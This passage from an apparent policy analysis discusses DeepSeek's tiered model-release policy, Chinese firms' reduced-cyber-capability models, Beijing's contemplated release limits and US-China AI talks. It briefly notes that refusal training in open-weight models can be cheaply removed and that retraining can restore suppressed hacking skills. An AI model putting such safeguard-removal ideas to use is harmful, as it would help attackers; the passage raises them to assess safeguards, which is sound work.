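Because the comparison is with closed models, L3, the strictest rule, will also rarely apply to a developer that remains four months behind. By the time DeepSeek matched Fable 5, the best American models would probably be stronger, so DeepSeek's model would be in L2. L3 would apply mostly if DeepSeek caught up with the leaders in some area.

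An American hold might delay a Chinese release without any order to DeepSeek. DeepSeek could hardly test its model against an American one it had no access to. If it left the held model out of the comparison, its own model would be more likely to count as L3 and face the stricter conditions. DeepSeek could avoid this by using published test results for the American model.

### Reasons to trust DeepSeek's policy and to doubt it

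According to 程, the policy requires every release to come with a model card that confirms the company followed the policy, summarises the test results and explains the decision to publish. Outsiders would easily notice if a card were missing. DeepSeek had also hired Concordia AI to evaluate DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, and Concordia published its assessment on November 25. That is better than no outside testing, but DeepSeek chose Concordia, which had also helped write the framework behind the red lines.

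DeepSeek makes the final decision itself. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee may invite outside experts but doesn't have to. The company documents the safety margin internally, so outsiders may learn that a margin exists without learning its size. 刘 doubts that companies will keep promises like these when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

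The evidence on DeepSeek's past testing is mixed. In September 2025, a person familiar with the company said it had tested its models for frontier risks, according to SCMP's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* (2025). Three months later, DeepSeek released V3.2 with a system card that mentioned no such tests, as Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out. Transformer thought V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, and acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run tests and kept the results private, which is consistent with the source's account. The new policy would at least require the company to publish a summary.

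It isn't clear whether the policy is still in force. By December 4 the file had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, so 观察者网 relied on copies users had saved. The site gave no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may have withdrawn the policy or taken the file down to correct a mistake.

DeepSeek may restore the file, but nobody has reported that the company held back a model because of it. The first real test will come when DeepSeek has a model stronger than any open competitor that would bring in customers if published. A staged release, with the model offered first through DeepSeek's API and the weights published some months later, would give defenders time, much as an American hold does.

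European law may give DeepSeek another reason to keep its promises. The EU has a voluntary code of practice that helps developers of the most capable general-purpose models show that they comply with the AI Act, and the four dangers in DeepSeek's policy closely match the ones in that code. DeepSeek may have written the policy partly for European regulators. If so, it would have more to lose by abandoning the policy, at least while it wanted European customers.

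### Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot

Alibaba and Tencent have instead released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber capabilities, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026). If this works, the companies can publish the weights without giving attackers the most dangerous hacking skills. Open models could then catch up in general ability while staying further behind in the skills a hold is meant to contain.

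How well the companies' safeguards work depends on what they changed. If they only trained a model to refuse requests for exploits, somebody could remove the refusals cheaply, as the House committees' report described for Zhipu. If they kept the relevant material out of training, the model would have learned less about exploits, and an attacker would have to train it in the missing skills. But writing an exploit depends heavily on understanding code, and neither company is likely to make its models bad at programming.

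Outsiders can download and test these models, so they don't have to rely on either company's claims. Besides testing the original models, they would need to retrain them, as a determined attacker would, and measure how much of the missing ability comes back.

Moonshot's most visible restriction is Kimi K3's licence condition for large hosting companies. It protects Moonshot's revenue, but a criminal would not worry about breaching a licence.

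Few Chinese developers have published safety results. Actualno cites an October analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found them for only about 31 (3.6%) of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released in recent years. Many of the rest were probably small or specialised and posed little danger, so the figure may make the companies look more careless than they were with their strongest models. Still, publishing such results routinely would be new for these companies.

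### The limits Beijing is considering

The Chinese government can order DeepSeek or Z.ai not to publish a model, but American officials cannot. So far its rules have mostly covered online services offered to the public in China, which companies must submit for vetting before launch.

Huang and Li reported in the summer that officials were discussing a stricter review. If a review found sensitive technology in a model, officials could require the developer to delay its public release or restrict access for some users, such as foreign companies. They were also considering tighter controls on exports of some AI technology and on foreign investment in Chinese AI companies. The reporters' unnamed sources said the talks were at an early stage.

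Beijing has a strong interest of its own in such limits and could impose them without pressure from Washington. Officials worry that other countries could use Chinese technology against China, and that companies reveal too much when they publish models and research papers. Western laboratories have already adopted some Chinese techniques for using computing power more efficiently.

The American holds also seem to have influenced Chinese regulators, who watched the restrictions on Anthropic's models. According to Huang and Li, the episode strengthened the regulators' view that governments must tightly control powerful AI. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if people consider models as strong as Mythos risky, "China will also not want them to be open". If the June holds helped persuade Beijing to delay Chinese releases, they may have gained more time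 indirectly than the 18 days of the order itself.

On the other hand, until recently Beijing encouraged the worldwide spread of Chinese models as a source of influence. Limits on foreign access would put off the customers that Chinese developers have been winning abroad. Officials might decide to protect a few technical secrets and let companies publish everything else.

A Chinese hold would also protect the United States from only some attackers. Under a rule against foreign access, a company would probably not publish its weights at all. A criminal in Europe then could not download the model, but Chinese intelligence services could presumably still use it. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited the danger of foreign military intelligence, which a hold run by Beijing would not address.

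### The talks between Washington and Beijing

After President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in September, the US government announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. The next exchange was due by November. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement.

Neither the channel nor the dialogue requires developers in either country to delay a model. But both governments have reason to fear a public model that can attack hospitals, banks or power grids, because each country has many of its own to protect. They could agree that developers would keep the weights of such models private for a set period while companies in both countries repaired their systems.

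Washington would struggle to offer the same restraint in return. Its testing framework is voluntary and reportedly excludes open models, and Trump has promised not to "stifle" AI. Chinese officials could reasonably ask what would happen if an American company refused to wait. US chip restrictions also give them reason to suspect that a shared delay would mainly help the United States stay ahead.

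An agreement not to publish weights would be easier to check than most agreements about AI, because people around the world would notice within hours if DeepSeek or Meta put a forbidden model online. The US and Chinese governments would find it harder to tell whether each other's intelligence services were already using such a model in private.
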